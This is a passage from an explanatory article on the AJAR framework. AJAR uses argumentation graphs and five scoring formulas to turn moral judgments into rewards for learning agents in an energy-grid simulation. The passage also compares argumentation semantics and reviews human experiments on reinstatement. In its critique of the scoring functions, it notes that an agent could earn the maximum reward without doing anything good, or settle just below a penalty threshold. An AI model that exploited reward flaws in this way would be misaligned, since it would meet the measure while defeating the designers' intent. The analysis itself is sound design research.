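|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 2,000 (100% of need) | 2,400 (120%) | 2,400 (120%) |
| Payoff | negative | negative | positive |
| Live arguments | B, G | B, G, O | B, G, P, O |
| Accepted in round 1 | G | O | O, P |
| Deleted in round 1 | B | G | G, B |
| Accepted in round 2 | none | B | none |
| Grounded extension | {G} | {O, B} | {O, P} |

In situation 1, nothing attacks G, so good comfort excuses the purchase. G is neutral, so no pro or con argument survives. The judge therefore counts the purchase neither against the household nor in its favor.

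The household in situation 2 consumed more than 110% of its need, so the graph includes argument O. O defeats G, which leaves nothing attacking B. The charge in B therefore survives and counts against the household.

In situation 3 the household has made money on its trades, so P applies too, and B now has two attackers. O defeats the other attacker, but P is enough to defeat B. The accepted arguments are O, which is neutral, and P, which is pro. Over-consumption doesn't change the verdict here, because the excuse it cancels is no longer needed to defeat B.

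In this graph, the judge accepts B exactly when B is live, P is not live, and either G is not live or O is live. A programmer could write that condition directly. The designer can unfold any graph without loops of attacks into such conditions, one for each argument. The conditions grow longer and more nested as the graph grows, and adding one arrow can change several of them at once.

Each situation adds one fact to the previous one, and that fact reverses the outcome for B. This can't happen in ordinary deductive logic, where a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added.

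In *Computational Argumentation*, Prakken (2025) illustrates the same pattern with a dispute about the press. One person argues that newspapers may not publish information about a politician's health without consent. The other replies that the politician is a cabinet minister whose illness might affect political functioning, so the information has public significance. Both principles seem acceptable, and at first neither conclusion prevails. The first person then answers that the illness is unlikely to have that effect, and that privacy takes priority in such a case. The original conclusion stands again, although nobody has withdrawn a premise.

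### A graph with loops

None of the running example's filtered graphs contains a loop. Chaput's thesis includes a more tangled graph with five abstract arguments and six attacks. Arguments *a* and *b* attack each other, *b* also attacks *c*, *c* attacks *e*, *d* attacks *c*, and *e* attacks *a*. Besides the mutual attack, there is a longer loop from *b* to *c*, *e*, *a* and back to *b*. Assuming all five arguments are live, the procedure needs three rounds to settle them:

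| Round | No attackers left | Deleted as a target | Remaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d* | *c* | *a*, *b*, *e* |
| 2 | *e* | *a* | *b* |
| 3 | *b* | none | none |

The grounded extension is {*b*, *d*, *e*}. These three arguments don't attack one another, and together they attack the other two. The arrow from *b* to *c* doesn't affect the result, because *d* already defeats *c* in the first round.

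The treatment of *b* shows how the procedure is sceptical. From the start, *b* attacks its only attacker, *a*, so the set {*b*} is admissible by Dung's definition. A more generous judge could accept *b* on that basis alone, but the procedure doesn't, because *a* and *b* attack each other. It accepts *b* only in the third round, once *e* has defeated *a*, and *e* in turn depends on *d*. Since *d* is the only argument without an attacker, the judge would accept nothing if its test were false.

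### The published affordability case

*Argumentation graphs* works through one judgment using the full affordability graph. The agent has bought a lot of energy and is very comfortable. It still has a positive payoff, and it has not over-consumed from the grid.

Filtering removes five of the 13 arguments: the three charges of over-consumption, "bad comfort", and the pro argument "not buy energy". The eight that remain are the four charges of buying energy, "average comfort", "good comfort", "positive payoff" and "bias". All four charges remain because the purchase exceeded even the highest threshold. "Average comfort" and "good comfort" both remain because comfort high enough to count as good also passes the lower threshold for average.

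Nothing in the filtered graph attacks "average comfort", "good comfort" or "positive payoff", so the judge accepts them in the first round. Together they defeat all four charges, including the one for the largest purchases. That charge was the only attacker of "bias", so the judge accepts "bias" in the second round.

Four arguments survive. They include two of the graph's three pros, "positive payoff" and "bias", and none of its seven cons. Chaput notes that, depending on the scoring function, the reward may be high but below the maximum, because the third pro could not apply to an agent that had bought so much.

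The case also shows more clearly why filtering comes first. In the unfiltered graph, the over-consumption charges defeat "good comfort", and "bad comfort" defeats "positive payoff". With both excuses defeated, the charges for the larger purchases survive, and the highest of them defeats "bias". If the judge discarded the false arguments only at that point, it would be left with several cons and no pros. It would then condemn an agent that the correct procedure clears, because of over-consumption and discomfort that never occurred.

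### Why AJAR uses the grounded extension

Argumentation researchers haven't agreed on which extension is best in general. Chaput chose the grounded extension because it is unique and quick to compute. If a graph could yield several extensions, the designer would have to add a rule for choosing among or combining them, and that rule would need a moral justification.

As Dvořák and Dunne point out, every graph also has exactly one *ideal extension*, a later proposal, so uniqueness alone doesn't justify choosing the grounded extension. Chaput's second reason, speed, favours the grounded extension over the ideal one. Speed also counts against some of the other candidates. For example, deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one *stable extension*, a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in time bounded by a fixed power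 of the graph's size.

For many graphs, the choice of extension does not change the verdict. Dung proved that a graph without endless chains of attack has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, stable and *preferred* (a maximal admissible set). In a finite graph, a chain of attacks can be endless only if it goes round a loop. Every filtered version of the running example has no loops, so in each of the three situations a judge using stable or preferred extensions would accept the same arguments as one using the grounded extension. The five-argument graph does have loops, but its grounded extension attacks every argument outside it, so it also has only one complete extension. The designers' choice affects the verdict only when a loop among the live arguments remains unresolved after everything outside the loop has been settled.

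## Turning the surviving arguments into a verdict

The scoring function, J, converts the grounded extension, which is a set of arguments, into the number a learning agent needs. It counts the accepted pros and cons and ignores the neutral arguments. Alcaraz gives one formula for J and leaves the choice to the designer. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* compares five formulas, and ethicsai's *Source code for ajar.judgment* implements all five.

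Chaput wants the score to have a fine *gradient*, meaning that better behaviour should earn a higher reward even when the improvement is small. Otherwise the learning algorithm gets no signal that the agent is improving. In particular, an action with more accepted pros than another and the same number of accepted cons should score higher. Two of the five formulas sometimes violate this requirement.

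### The five formulas

Let *p* and *c* be the numbers of accepted pros and cons. Let *m* and *n* be the numbers of pros and cons in the full graph, including those that are false in the situation. Let *r* be the largest *p* + *c* that the program has computed so far, including for the current action.

- *simple* = *p* / (*p* + *c*), or 0.5 if *p* and *c* are both zero
- *diff* = *p*/*m* − *c*/*n*
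- *ratio* = (*p*² − *c*²) / *r*
- *grad* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *p*/*m* − 0.5 × *c*/*n*
- *offset* = (1 + *p*) / (1 + *c*), or 1 if that is smaller

The Simple score is the share of pros among the accepted pros and cons, and all four published energy-grid graphs use it by default. If all the accepted arguments are on one side, their number doesn't affect the score, so an agent with four accepted cons and no accepted pros scores zero and would still score zero with three cons.

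Diff compares the accepted arguments with all those in the graph, so three pros out of a possible four give a score of 0.75. Chaput interprets this as the agent having done well but not as well as it could have. However, the score can reach the top of its range only if all the pros can be accepted together, and the bottom only if all the cons can. In the published inclusiveness graph, one con applies to buildings whose comfort is at least 10 points above the average, and another to buildings at least 10 points below it. No building can meet both conditions, so at most three of the four cons can be accepted and the lowest possible diff score is −0.75.

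Ratio avoids this by using the largest number of pros and cons that has occurred. Grad starts at 0.5, moves up a step for each pro and down a step for each con, and stays between 0 and 1. Offset adds one to each count so that neither can be zero. With no pros, three cons score 1/4 and four cons score 1/5, whereas simple gives both cases the same score. Offset still caps scores at 1, so it doesn't fix the same problem at the upper end.

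### Scores for the running example

The running example has two pros (positive payoff and bought no energy) and one con (bought much energy). Good comfort excused the household's large purchase in situation 1, nothing excused it in situation 2, and a positive payoff excused it in situation 3. The last row of the table adds a household that bought nothing and lost no money. The ratio column assumes the record, *r*, is already 2.

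| | Pros, cons | simple | diff | ratio | grad | offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Situation 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Situation 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Bought nothing | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All five functions rank situation 2 last. Diff, ratio and grad also rank the other three in the same order. Simple ranks the household that bought nothing equal to the one that bought a lot and made money, and offset ranks both equal to the household with the excused purchase.

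The scores aren't on a common scale. A score of 0.5 is neutral under simple and grad, fairly good under diff, and the worst possible under offset. In the worked example from *Argumentation graphs*, with two of three possible pros and no cons, diff gives 0.67 and grad gives 0.83, while simple and offset give the maximum score.

### Diff and grad are nearly the same function

The function grad equals 0.5 + 0.5 × diff, so grad and diff rank any set of actions in the same order, and over a fixed number of steps the same behaviour maximises total reward under both. But grad is higher than diff unless diff is exactly 1, so a higher average reward under grad is not evidence that the agents behaved better.

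The code makes one exception for graphs with no pros or no cons at all: grad returns 0.5 for every action, whereas diff treats the missing side as zero and still scores the other. A designer who lists only cons for a value could therefore still compare actions with diff, but not with grad.

Both functions also make an argument's weight depend on how many others have the same role. Under grad, a pro in the running example is worth 0.25 and a con is worth 0.5. The published affordability graph has three pros and seven cons, so a pro is worth about 0.17 and a con about 0.07. One pro therefore outweighs two cons, although nothing about affordability makes a pro more important than a con.

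Adding an argument can change a situation's score even when the argument is false in that situation. If the designer adds a third pro to the running example, the score of situation 3 under grad falls from 0.75 to 0.67, although the household did nothing differently. This is awkward for a method whose main attraction is that people can extend the graph piece by piece.

### Problems with offset and ratio

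Chaput notes that offset gives 1 to every action without accepted cons. Because offset caps the fraction (1 + *p*) / (1 + *c*) at 1, it also gives 1 to any action where *p* is at least *c*, such as one with three pros and three cons.

This would matter in the published graph for security of supply, which has an always-live pro and an always-live con. A household at 92% comfort when energy is plentiful has one pro and one con, because the graph cancels the credit for average comfort in that case. If the household raises its comfort to 97% without over-consuming, it has three pros and no cons. Its score rises from 0.5 to 1 under simple but is 1 both times under offset, so under offset the agent would have no reason to improve.

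Offset also gives the maximum score when the judge accepts no pros or cons. Under the inclusiveness graph, a building with average comfort that gives nothing away meets none of the conditions for a pro or a con, so Offset would give it the same score as a generous neighbour. An agent could therefore get the maximum score without doing anything good, as long as it avoided every con.

Ratio has a different fault: its result can fall outside the range −1 to 1. Since *p*² − *c*² equals (*p* − *c*)(*p* + *c*), an action that sets or equals the record *r* scores exactly *p* − *c*. With no cons, two pros score 2 and three pros score 3. Dividing by *r*² instead would keep the result between −1 and 1, because neither *p*² nor *c*² can exceed *r*².

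The scale of ratio also changes over time. An action with a single pro scores 1 while the record is 1, 0.5 when the record reaches 2, and 0.33 when it reaches 3. The agent's reward for the same behaviour falls because some other action had more accepted arguments. All judges that use ratio share one record, because ethicsai's code stores it on the function. An hour with unusually many accepted arguments under sustainability can therefore lower later rewards under affordability. An action with no accepted pros or cons scores 0.5 while the record is zero, and 0 once the record has risen.

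### Counting reasons

All five functions count arguments, so the score depends on how finely the designer has divided each reason. Suppose a household at 85% comfort bought 60% of its need and didn't over-consume. Under the published affordability graph, the judge accepts the always-live pro argument "bias" and three arguments against the purchase, so the simple function gives 0.25. A designer with the same view of the purchase could have drawn a single argument against buying more than 50%, and the score would then be 0.5.

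Some of this is deliberate, since a series of rising thresholds is meant to make a larger purchase count for more. But the scoring function determines how much crossing each threshold lowers the score. The next table shows a household with comfort below 90% and no over-consumption as its purchases grow.

| Energy bought (% of need) | Pros, cons | simple | grad | offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
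| Over 10, up to 30 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Over 30, up to 50 | 1, 2 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Over 50, up to 75 | 1, 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Over 75 | 0, 4 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2 |

Under simple, the first rung lowers the reward by half the available amount, and the third lowers it by 0.08. Under offset, the first rung doesn't lower the reward. Simple gives different scores to purchases above 10% only because the "bias" argument is always active. Without it, all of those purchases would score 0.

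Grad gives each of the first three rungs the same penalty, but it still has the problem. Four of the graph's seven cons are for buying, and the other three are for over-consumption. If the designer merged the four into one, the graph would have only four cons, and the total penalty for over-consumption would rise from 0.21 to 0.375. Adding rungs to one ladder therefore reduces the penalty for other kinds of bad behaviour.

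Duval's earlier rule-based judges gave exactly one evaluation (moral, immoral or neutral) to each of the six quantities an agent sets, so a designer couldn't add weight to a reason by splitting it. But the weights then depended on how the simulator happened to divide an action into quantities, which is no better as a moral principle.

Counting arguments is difficult because the same reasons can be divided into arguments in different ways. "Bought most of its energy" and "spent a lot on energy" might be two objections, or one objection described twice. The attacks between arguments don't determine which, so the designer has to decide how much weight each consideration should have and then choose the number of arguments to match.

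### What a score of 0.5 can mean

Under simple, an action scores 0.5 if the judge accepts no pros or cons, and also if it accepts equal numbers of each. Chaput points out the same ambiguity in the rule-based judges. Three buildings show how it arises in the published inclusiveness graph:

- A household has average comfort and gave no energy away. No argument is live.
- A school has comfort 7 points above the average and gave no energy away. Being a school excuses the charge.
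- A household has comfort 7 points above the average and gave away 15% of its need. The judge accepts one con for the comfort and one pro for the gift.

All three buildings score 0.5. The value was not relevant to the first building's action, the second building had an adequate excuse, and the third did something good and something bad. Someone who wanted to improve the third building's behaviour would need to know about this conflict, which the score does not show.

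None of the five functions can distinguish the first two. According to ethicsai's *ajar.afdm.AFDM*, the software marks whether each argument is live, then overwrites that mark with whether the judge accepted the argument.

A designer can ensure that the judge always accepts at least one pro or con by adding arguments that are active in every situation. In the published affordability graph, for example, only the con argument about buying more than 75% can defeat "bias", so the judge always accepts one or the other. The graphs for sustainability and security of supply also guarantee at least one accepted pro or con. In these three graphs, a score of 0.5 under simple therefore always means that the accepted pros and cons are evenly balanced, although they may include an argument the designer added as a starting point.

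### Where "acceptable" begins

The documentation for ethicsai's argument class describes the choice between moral and immoral as binary, but the judge returns a degree. To get a yes-or-no answer, someone has to choose a cut-off for how many good arguments are enough, because the grounded extension only determines which arguments survive.

A score of 0.5 is neutral under both simple and grad, but using it as the cut-off would give conflicting verdicts on the household in the table above that bought between 30% and 50% of its need. With the same accepted arguments, the household scores 0.33 under simple and 0.52 under grad, so its behaviour would be acceptable only under grad.

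A designer could avoid numbers by calling an action unacceptable if any con survives. Splitting a charge into several wouldn't change the verdict. But a household that bought 11% of its need would get the same verdict as one that bought 80%, and every building would fail unless an argument defeated the always-live con in the sustainability graph. The rule suits an obligation, which an agent either meets or breaks, better than a value that an agent can respect to different degrees.

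A learning agent doesn't need a cut-off, because it only has to find out which behaviour earns more reward, but regulators and users need one if they want to know whether the agent's behaviour was good enough. They can't judge that from a score of 0.7 unless they also know the scoring function, the graph and the standard they are applying.

### Thresholds and coarse scores

A better scoring function can't recover an improvement that falls between two thresholds. Each argument's test has already turned a quantity into a yes or no, and the scoring function receives only the counts, so two situations with the same counts get the same score (for ratio, as long as the record hasn't changed).

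In the published affordability graph, for instance, a building that cuts its consumption from 20% to 12% above its need still has the same con. A cut from 21% to 19% removes a con, although it saves only a quarter as much energy.

An agent that learns by trial and error gets no guidance between thresholds. It has to happen to try a change large enough to cross one, and then it has no incentive to go further. If taking 9.9% more energy than it needs triggers no argument against it, an agent that benefits from extra energy may well settle there. This is acceptable where the threshold is a real limit, such as the capacity of a cable. It is harder to defend where the designer picked round numbers to approximate a concern about waste that grows gradually.

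### Formulas, weights and reasons

One alternative is a numerical formula, such as Chaput's example of consumption minus 110% of the average. This value rises with consumption, so a designer would have to reverse its sign to use it as a reward.

The formula cannot represent excuses, which were the reason for using a graph. A designer could combine the two, using the graph to determine whether the charge of over-consumption stands and the formula to set the size of the penalty. An energy shortage could then remove the penalty entirely, while in ordinary hours every watt-hour would affect it. This seems to be the most direct way to fix the problem with thresholds, but a lawyer or ethicist would then have to check the formula as well as the graph.

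Weighted arguments address the counting problem more directly. Chaput proposes adding the weights of the surviving pros and subtracting those of the surviving cons. If each of the four charges for buying had a weight of a quarter, the charges against the household that bought 60% of its need would total three quarters instead of three. The designer could add more charges without increasing their total weight, but would have to justify the weights openly.

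To solve the threshold problem, the weight of a charge would have to grow with the excess. With fixed weights, excesses of 12% and 20% would still activate the same arguments. Chaput also mentions fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "consumed too much" can be partly true.

The judge can report the accepted arguments along with the number. The AJAR software already records the arguments accepted at the last step, so reporting them would take little extra work. In Chaput's example of the agent that hoards energy to give it away, the rewards might alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, and only the accepted arguments would show why.

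Listing the accepted arguments would also distinguish the three buildings that scored 0.5. The list would be empty for the first, contain only "school" for the second, and contain the comfort charge and the gift for the third. But a school with average comfort would have the same list as the second building, so a complete report should also include the charges that were true but excused.

Other designs for moral judges don't use a score. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), when an agent acts impermissibly, the judge sends it the obligation it should have fulfilled and the reason for that obligation. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops the idea with an agent that must choose between rushing to rescue someone from the water and making sure it pushes nobody off a bridge. If the judge prioritizes the rescue and the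 agent doesn't, the judge sends back the obligation to rescue, together with the fact that someone is drowning.

That agent has a separate reasoning module that can use the correction to revise its priorities. The learning agents on the energy grid have no such module and learn only from the reward, so a list of arguments would not help them learn, though it would help the people who check and repair the judge.

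## When the grounded extension gives no verdict or the wrong one

The judge builds the grounded extension starting from live arguments that have no attackers, so if every live argument has an attacker, the extension is empty. The judge then has no pros or cons to count, whatever the agent did. In a finite graph, this can happen only if some of the attacks form a loop.

Removing one argument can leave the grounded extension with no verdict. In the five-argument graph from *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, *d* is the only argument without an attacker, and the judge settles every argument when *d* is present. If *d* is false, the filter removes it. Among the remaining four arguments, *a* and *b* attack each other, *b* also attacks *c*, *c* attacks *e*, and *e* attacks *a*. Each still has an attacker, so the judge settles none of them.

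### Preferred and stable extensions

A *semantics* is a rule for selecting extensions. Two of Dung's other semantics can accept more arguments than grounded semantics does. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Every stable extension is preferred, but not every preferred extension is stable. A graph always has at least one preferred extension but may have no stable one. The grounded extension lies inside every preferred extension, so a judge that switches from grounded to preferred semantics keeps every argument it had accepted.

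Without *d*, the five-argument graph has two preferred extensions, {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *e*}. In the first, *a* attacks *b* and *c* attacks *e*, which defends the set against every attack. In the second, *b* attacks both *a* and *c*. Each set attacks every argument outside it, so both are also stable.

The judge now has two answers instead of none, and they share no arguments. If *a* were a pro argument, *b* a con argument and the rest neutral, the judge would clear the agent under the first extension and condemn it under the second. The designer therefore needs another rule. *Sceptical* acceptance keeps only the arguments that belong to every extension, which leaves none here. *Credulous* acceptance keeps any argument that belongs to at least one extension, so it keeps all four here, even though they attack one another.

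### Two reasons that defeat each other

The simplest loop between two arguments is a mutual attack. Prakken gives the standard example: Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. The grounded extension is empty, and each argument forms a preferred extension by itself.

A designer can create this situation by adding a single arrow. In the running example, P (positive payoff) attacks B (bought much energy). Suppose a second designer thinks a household shouldn't get credit for a profit if it relied heavily on bought energy, and adds an arrow from B to P. Consider a household that buys 60% of its need, makes a profit, and has 90% comfort. Under the original graph, the judge accepts P and the simple scoring function gives 1. Under the new graph, the judge accepts nothing and the score is 0.5, the same as for an action unrelated to affordability.

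If the household's comfort had been 99%, G (good comfort) would have defeated B and the judge would have accepted P again, even though G is about comfort and the dispute was about profit. If the household had also over-consumed, O would have defeated G and the deadlock would have returned. A designer who checks only a few typical cases could easily miss the deadlock.

The judge accepts neither B nor P, but does not reject them either. Prakken calls an argument *overruled* if an accepted argument attacks it, and *defensible* if it is neither accepted nor overruled. Defensible arguments can still keep others from being accepted, so some researchers call them zombie arguments. In Prakken's example, Dixon may or may not be a pacifist, for the same reasons as Nixon. A third argument is that Dixon has a gun because he lives in Chicago. The argument that he is a pacifist, and so has no gun, keeps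 the judge from accepting this one, even though the judge never accepts that he is a pacifist.

Moral graphs can have the same problem. Suppose B also attacked a pro argument that is always live, as the highest charge does in the published affordability graph. The deadlocked household would lose that pro argument because of B, even though B is not in the grounded extension.

AJAR's scoring functions treat overruled and defensible charges alike, since they count only accepted arguments. The deletion procedure distinguishes them, because the defensible arguments are those left over when it stops. A judge could report the defensible arguments and the lack of a verdict, instead of returning a number that looks like a neutral verdict. Designers can also break ties in advance by ranking the stakeholders who raised the arguments, or the values behind them.

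### Arguments that hold on every view

Sometimes a deadlock doesn't seem to matter. Suppose a driver missed an appointment that she had promised to keep. There are four arguments:

- *d*: she broke her promise.
- *c*: she stopped to help an injured cyclist, so she has an excuse. This attacks *d*.
- *a*: one witness says that an ambulance had already taken the cyclist away. This attacks *c*.
- *b*: another witness says that the cyclist was unhurt and had ridden off. This also attacks *c*.

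The witnesses contradict each other, so *a* and *b* attack each other. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*}. The charge, *d*, belongs to both, so a judge that uses sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics upholds it. Researchers call this *floating* reinstatement, because the status of *c* and *d* doesn't depend on which of *a* and *b* is accepted.

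The case for accepting *d* is that the cyclist needed no help according to both witnesses, so the excuse fails whichever one is right. If the judge withholds judgment, the driver escapes blame because of a disagreement that doesn't affect her case.

The case for withholding judgment is that both witnesses could be wrong. Each gives the judge a reason to doubt the other, and if neither is reliable, the cyclist may have been lying injured in the road after all. The preferred extensions leave out this possibility because each sides with one witness. The philosopher John Horty devoted a 2002 paper to such cases. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) recount in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* that he had not done a formal survey, but wrote that most people he showed his example to "are suspicious of the floating conclusion".

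Prakken doesn't think either answer is simply right. He distinguishes two senses in which an argument can be justified, and notes that the arguments defending *d* are only defensible, whereas in ordinary reinstatement the defender is itself justified. Which sense is better may depend on the application.

If *a* and *b* cover all the possibilities, one of them must be right, so there is little reason to withhold judgment. In AJAR, the arguments' tests check facts in a simulator, so two contradictory reports can't both be live. When two live arguments attack each other, they are therefore true considerations that compete, and the designer has to decide whether one must prevail or they can cancel each other out.

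Withholding judgment can help or hurt the agent. It spares the driver a charge, but if *d* were a pro argument and *c* an objection to it, the agent would lose credit that it deserved on either view.

### Loops that preferred semantics can't resolve

Suppose three buildings compete for the last energy in a shared battery. One person ranks need above whose turn it is, another ranks turns above payment, and a third ranks payment above need. If a designer combines these rankings, the arguments from need, turns and payment attack one another in a circle.

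No set containing one of these arguments is admissible, because a single argument doesn't attack its own attacker and any two of the arguments conflict. The empty set is therefore both the grounded extension and the only preferred one. There is no stable extension, because the empty set attacks nothing. Loops with an odd number of arguments generally cause this problem, whereas those with an even number, such as a mutual attack, can be split into two sides.

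A self-attacking argument is a loop of length one. Prakken gives an example based on the liar paradox. Monks tend to tell the truth, so Hendrik, who is a monk, tells the truth. But Hendrik says that he lies, so the argument attacks itself. Suppose such an argument, *a*, also attacks *b*. No conflict-free set can contain *a*, so *a* can never be accepted, but it still blocks *b* because nothing defends *b*. Both the grounded and the preferred extension are therefore empty. If the designer of a moral graph accidentally drew an arrow from an excuse to itself, the charge that the excuse attacks would stay undecided.

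Baroni, Giacomin and Guida proposed *CF2 semantics* in 2005 to deal with odd loops. It works through the graph in stages:

1. Divide the arguments into groups, so that two arguments are in the same group if a path of attacks leads from each to the other. An argument that isn't in a loop with others forms its own group.
2. Start with a group that no outside argument attacks. Choose a set of its arguments that is conflict-free and can't be enlarged without creating a conflict.
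3. Delete the arguments in other groups that the chosen ones attack, and repeat with what is left.

For the three buildings, CF2 gives three extensions with one argument each, which still doesn't settle who should get the energy. But if all three arguments attack a fourth, and the fourth attacks a fifth, every CF2 extension contains the fifth, whereas preferred semantics accepts nothing. CF2 also accepts *b* in the self-attack example, because the largest conflict-free set in *a*'s group is empty, so nothing deletes *b*.

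CF2 does this by dropping the requirement that a set defend its members. A CF2 extension can include an argument without countering the attack on it, so a judge can no longer trace every accepted charge to unattacked arguments.

### When to use another semantics

Alcaraz writes that the grounded extension may lead to undesired behaviour in graphs with mutual attacks, self-attacks or other cycles, and advises using another semantics for these graphs, such as preferred semantics. The table applies this advice to the examples above.

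| Live graph | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | In every preferred extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-argument graph without *d* | empty | {*a*, *c*}, {*b*, *e*} | none |
| Mutual attack | empty | {*a*}, {*b*} | none |
| Driver and two witnesses | empty | {*a*, *d*}, {*b*, *d*} | *d* |
| Circle of three | empty | empty | none |
| Self-attack | empty | empty | none |

If the judge keeps only arguments that hold in every extension, the advice changes one result out of five. A designer could instead score each preferred extension and take the average. For B and P, this gives (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the same score as the empty grounded extension gives. Taking the lowest score would discourage agents from creating deadlocks, but it would also punish a household for any unresolved charge against it.

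The shape of the graph is also too broad a test. The full five-argument graph has a mutual attack and a longer cycle, but *d* breaks the deadlock when it is live, so changing the semantics does not change the result.

Alcaraz still recommends the grounded extension for the norm judges he describes later in the thesis, because it is unique and quick to compute. He allows preferred semantics if the designer specifies how to read the result, for instance by sceptical acceptance, and warns that a stable extension may not exist.

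When a graph is as small as AJAR's, its designer can look for deadlocks before training. A graph with 13 arguments has at most 2¹³ = 8,192 sets of live arguments, many of them impossible. A program can run the deletion procedure on each set and list the sets where any arguments are left over. The designer can then decide each case individually, usually by removing an arrow or adding an argument that breaks the tie. This seems better than changing the semantics, which would settle some of the cases by a general rule that nobody chose for moral reasons.

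### One excuse is enough

The grounded extension can also give a clear verdict that seems wrong. Because one undefeated excuse removes a charge completely, comfort of 98% excuses a household that bought 150% of its need as fully as one that bought 51%. Additional excuses make no difference, so a household with both good comfort and a positive payoff is no better excused than one with only one of these.

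This is reasonable for strict exceptions. A driver with a valid permit may use a bus lane, and a second permit wouldn't make driving there more acceptable. It is less reasonable for mitigating circumstances, which people often weigh against how serious the act was.

### Graded strengths

*Graded* semantics gives each argument a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. In one well-known version, the h-categoriser, the strength of an argument is

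strength = 1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' strengths)

An argument with no attackers has strength 1. If O attacks G and G attacks B, then O has strength 1, G has 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and B has 1/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67. The next table compares the strength of B with its status under grounded semantics as the other arguments become live.

| Live arguments | B under grounded semantics | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|
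| B | accepted | 1 |
| B, O, G | accepted | 0.67 |
| B, G | defeated | 0.5 |
| B, O, G, P | defeated | 0.4 |
| B, G, P | defeated | 0.33 |

Two excuses now weaken the charge more than one does, and an excuse that has itself been attacked has less effect. The formula also gives a result for loops. Two arguments that attack each other have the same strength *x*, where *x* = 1/(1 + *x*), so *x* is about 0.62. Each argument in the circle of three also has this strength. In the driver's case, each witness's argument has strength 0.62, the excuse has 0.45 and the charge has 0.69, so the charge is the strongest of the four.

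An excuse never removes a charge completely. One unattacked excuse halves the charge's strength, and it takes nine to reduce it to 0.1. This is too harsh for strict exceptions, such as the permit, which should remove the charge entirely. An excuse also lowers the charge from 1 to 0.67 even when over-consumption should cancel that excuse.

The formula doesn't solve the problem of grave charges and slight excuses either, because every argument starts with the same strength. A designer can fix this by giving each argument a weight and using that weight as the numerator instead of 1. If the charge B has weight 1 and a slight excuse has weight 0.1, B's strength falls only to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91.

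A graded semantics would also need a new scoring function. If the judge summed strengths instead of counting arguments, the score would be the pros' share of the total strength. A household with a large purchase and good comfort has no pros and a con of strength 0.5, so it would score 0/(0 + 0.5) = 0. Without an excuse, the con would be stronger, but the score would still be 0. A function that subtracts the strength of the cons from a neutral starting point would give the two cases different scores.

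Chaput's group plans to build a graded version of AJAR. *Vers l’explication du comportement d’agents IA éthiquement alignés*, a January presentation (Chaput, 2026), describes a two-year project with Guillaume Müller, Maxime Morge and Bruno Yun. The group plans an internship in 2026 to design a reward function that uses a graded semantics and to develop a systematic way of building the graph from one or more moral values. The plan doesn't specify a formula. The group plans a second internship in 2027 to explain the rewards through a dialogue and to design an experiment on whether non-specialists can understand AJAR's judgments.

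The group will use a new simulation called Ethical Gardeners. Agents move around a grid, planting flowers that reduce pollution and later harvesting and selling them. The values come from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and they can conflict. For instance, the species that best reduces pollution harms biodiversity if the agents plant it everywhere. Many of these concerns are matters of degree, so the simulation should be a good test of whether graded strengths improve on all-or-nothing defeat.

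### How people judge such arguments

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people accept the arguments that are acceptable under these theories. Rahwan and his co-workers ran the first such experiments on reinstatement. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai, and gave them short arguments about everyday matters. In one example, the first argument is that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. The second is that the battery is working because it was changed that day, and the third is that it can't have been changed because the garage was closed.

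Participants rated the conclusion of the first argument from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Averaged over six sets of arguments, their ratings were:

- 5.9 for the first argument alone
- 4.0 after the attack
- 5.2 after the attack on the attacker

The last argument therefore restored 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost. This supports reinstatement, but under Dung's theory the first argument should have recovered fully.

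One reason may be that participants didn't regard the attacker as completely defeated. In a check with 18 other people, the third argument lowered confidence in the attacker's conclusion only from 5.1 to 4.1, which is about the middle of the scale. A semantics that treats the attacker as rejected therefore discounts it more than these people did.

In a second experiment, Rahwan and colleagues compared ordinary and floating reinstatement, with 47 participants split between them. In one floating example, two conflicting arguments both imply that Cody is not a bird, one because he is a rabbit and the other because he is a cat. Grounded semantics predicts that such arguments won't restore confidence in the original conclusion, while preferred semantics predicts that they will. Floating reinstatement did restore confidence, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of ordinary reinstatement.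 It also didn't matter whether participants favoured one of the two conflicting arguments. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it is evidence against the grounded prediction.

In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the first experiment online with more people. They recruited 130 participants for each of three versions and analysed the 309 complete responses. In the version closest to the original, the average rating was 5.61 for the first argument alone and 5.21 after reinstatement. Showing all the arguments at once gave a similar rating, 5.12. Explaining the general principles beforehand raised the ratings both before the attack and after reinstatement, but a gap remained.

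Some researchers cite this gap in support of graded semantics, in which an argument is stronger if it has fewer attackers. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues think this conclusion is premature. Participants may have understood the arguments differently from the experimenters, for example by assuming that the battery argument also attacks its attacker. Lower confidence would then be consistent with ordinary preferred semantics. The order of the arguments may also have affected the ratings.

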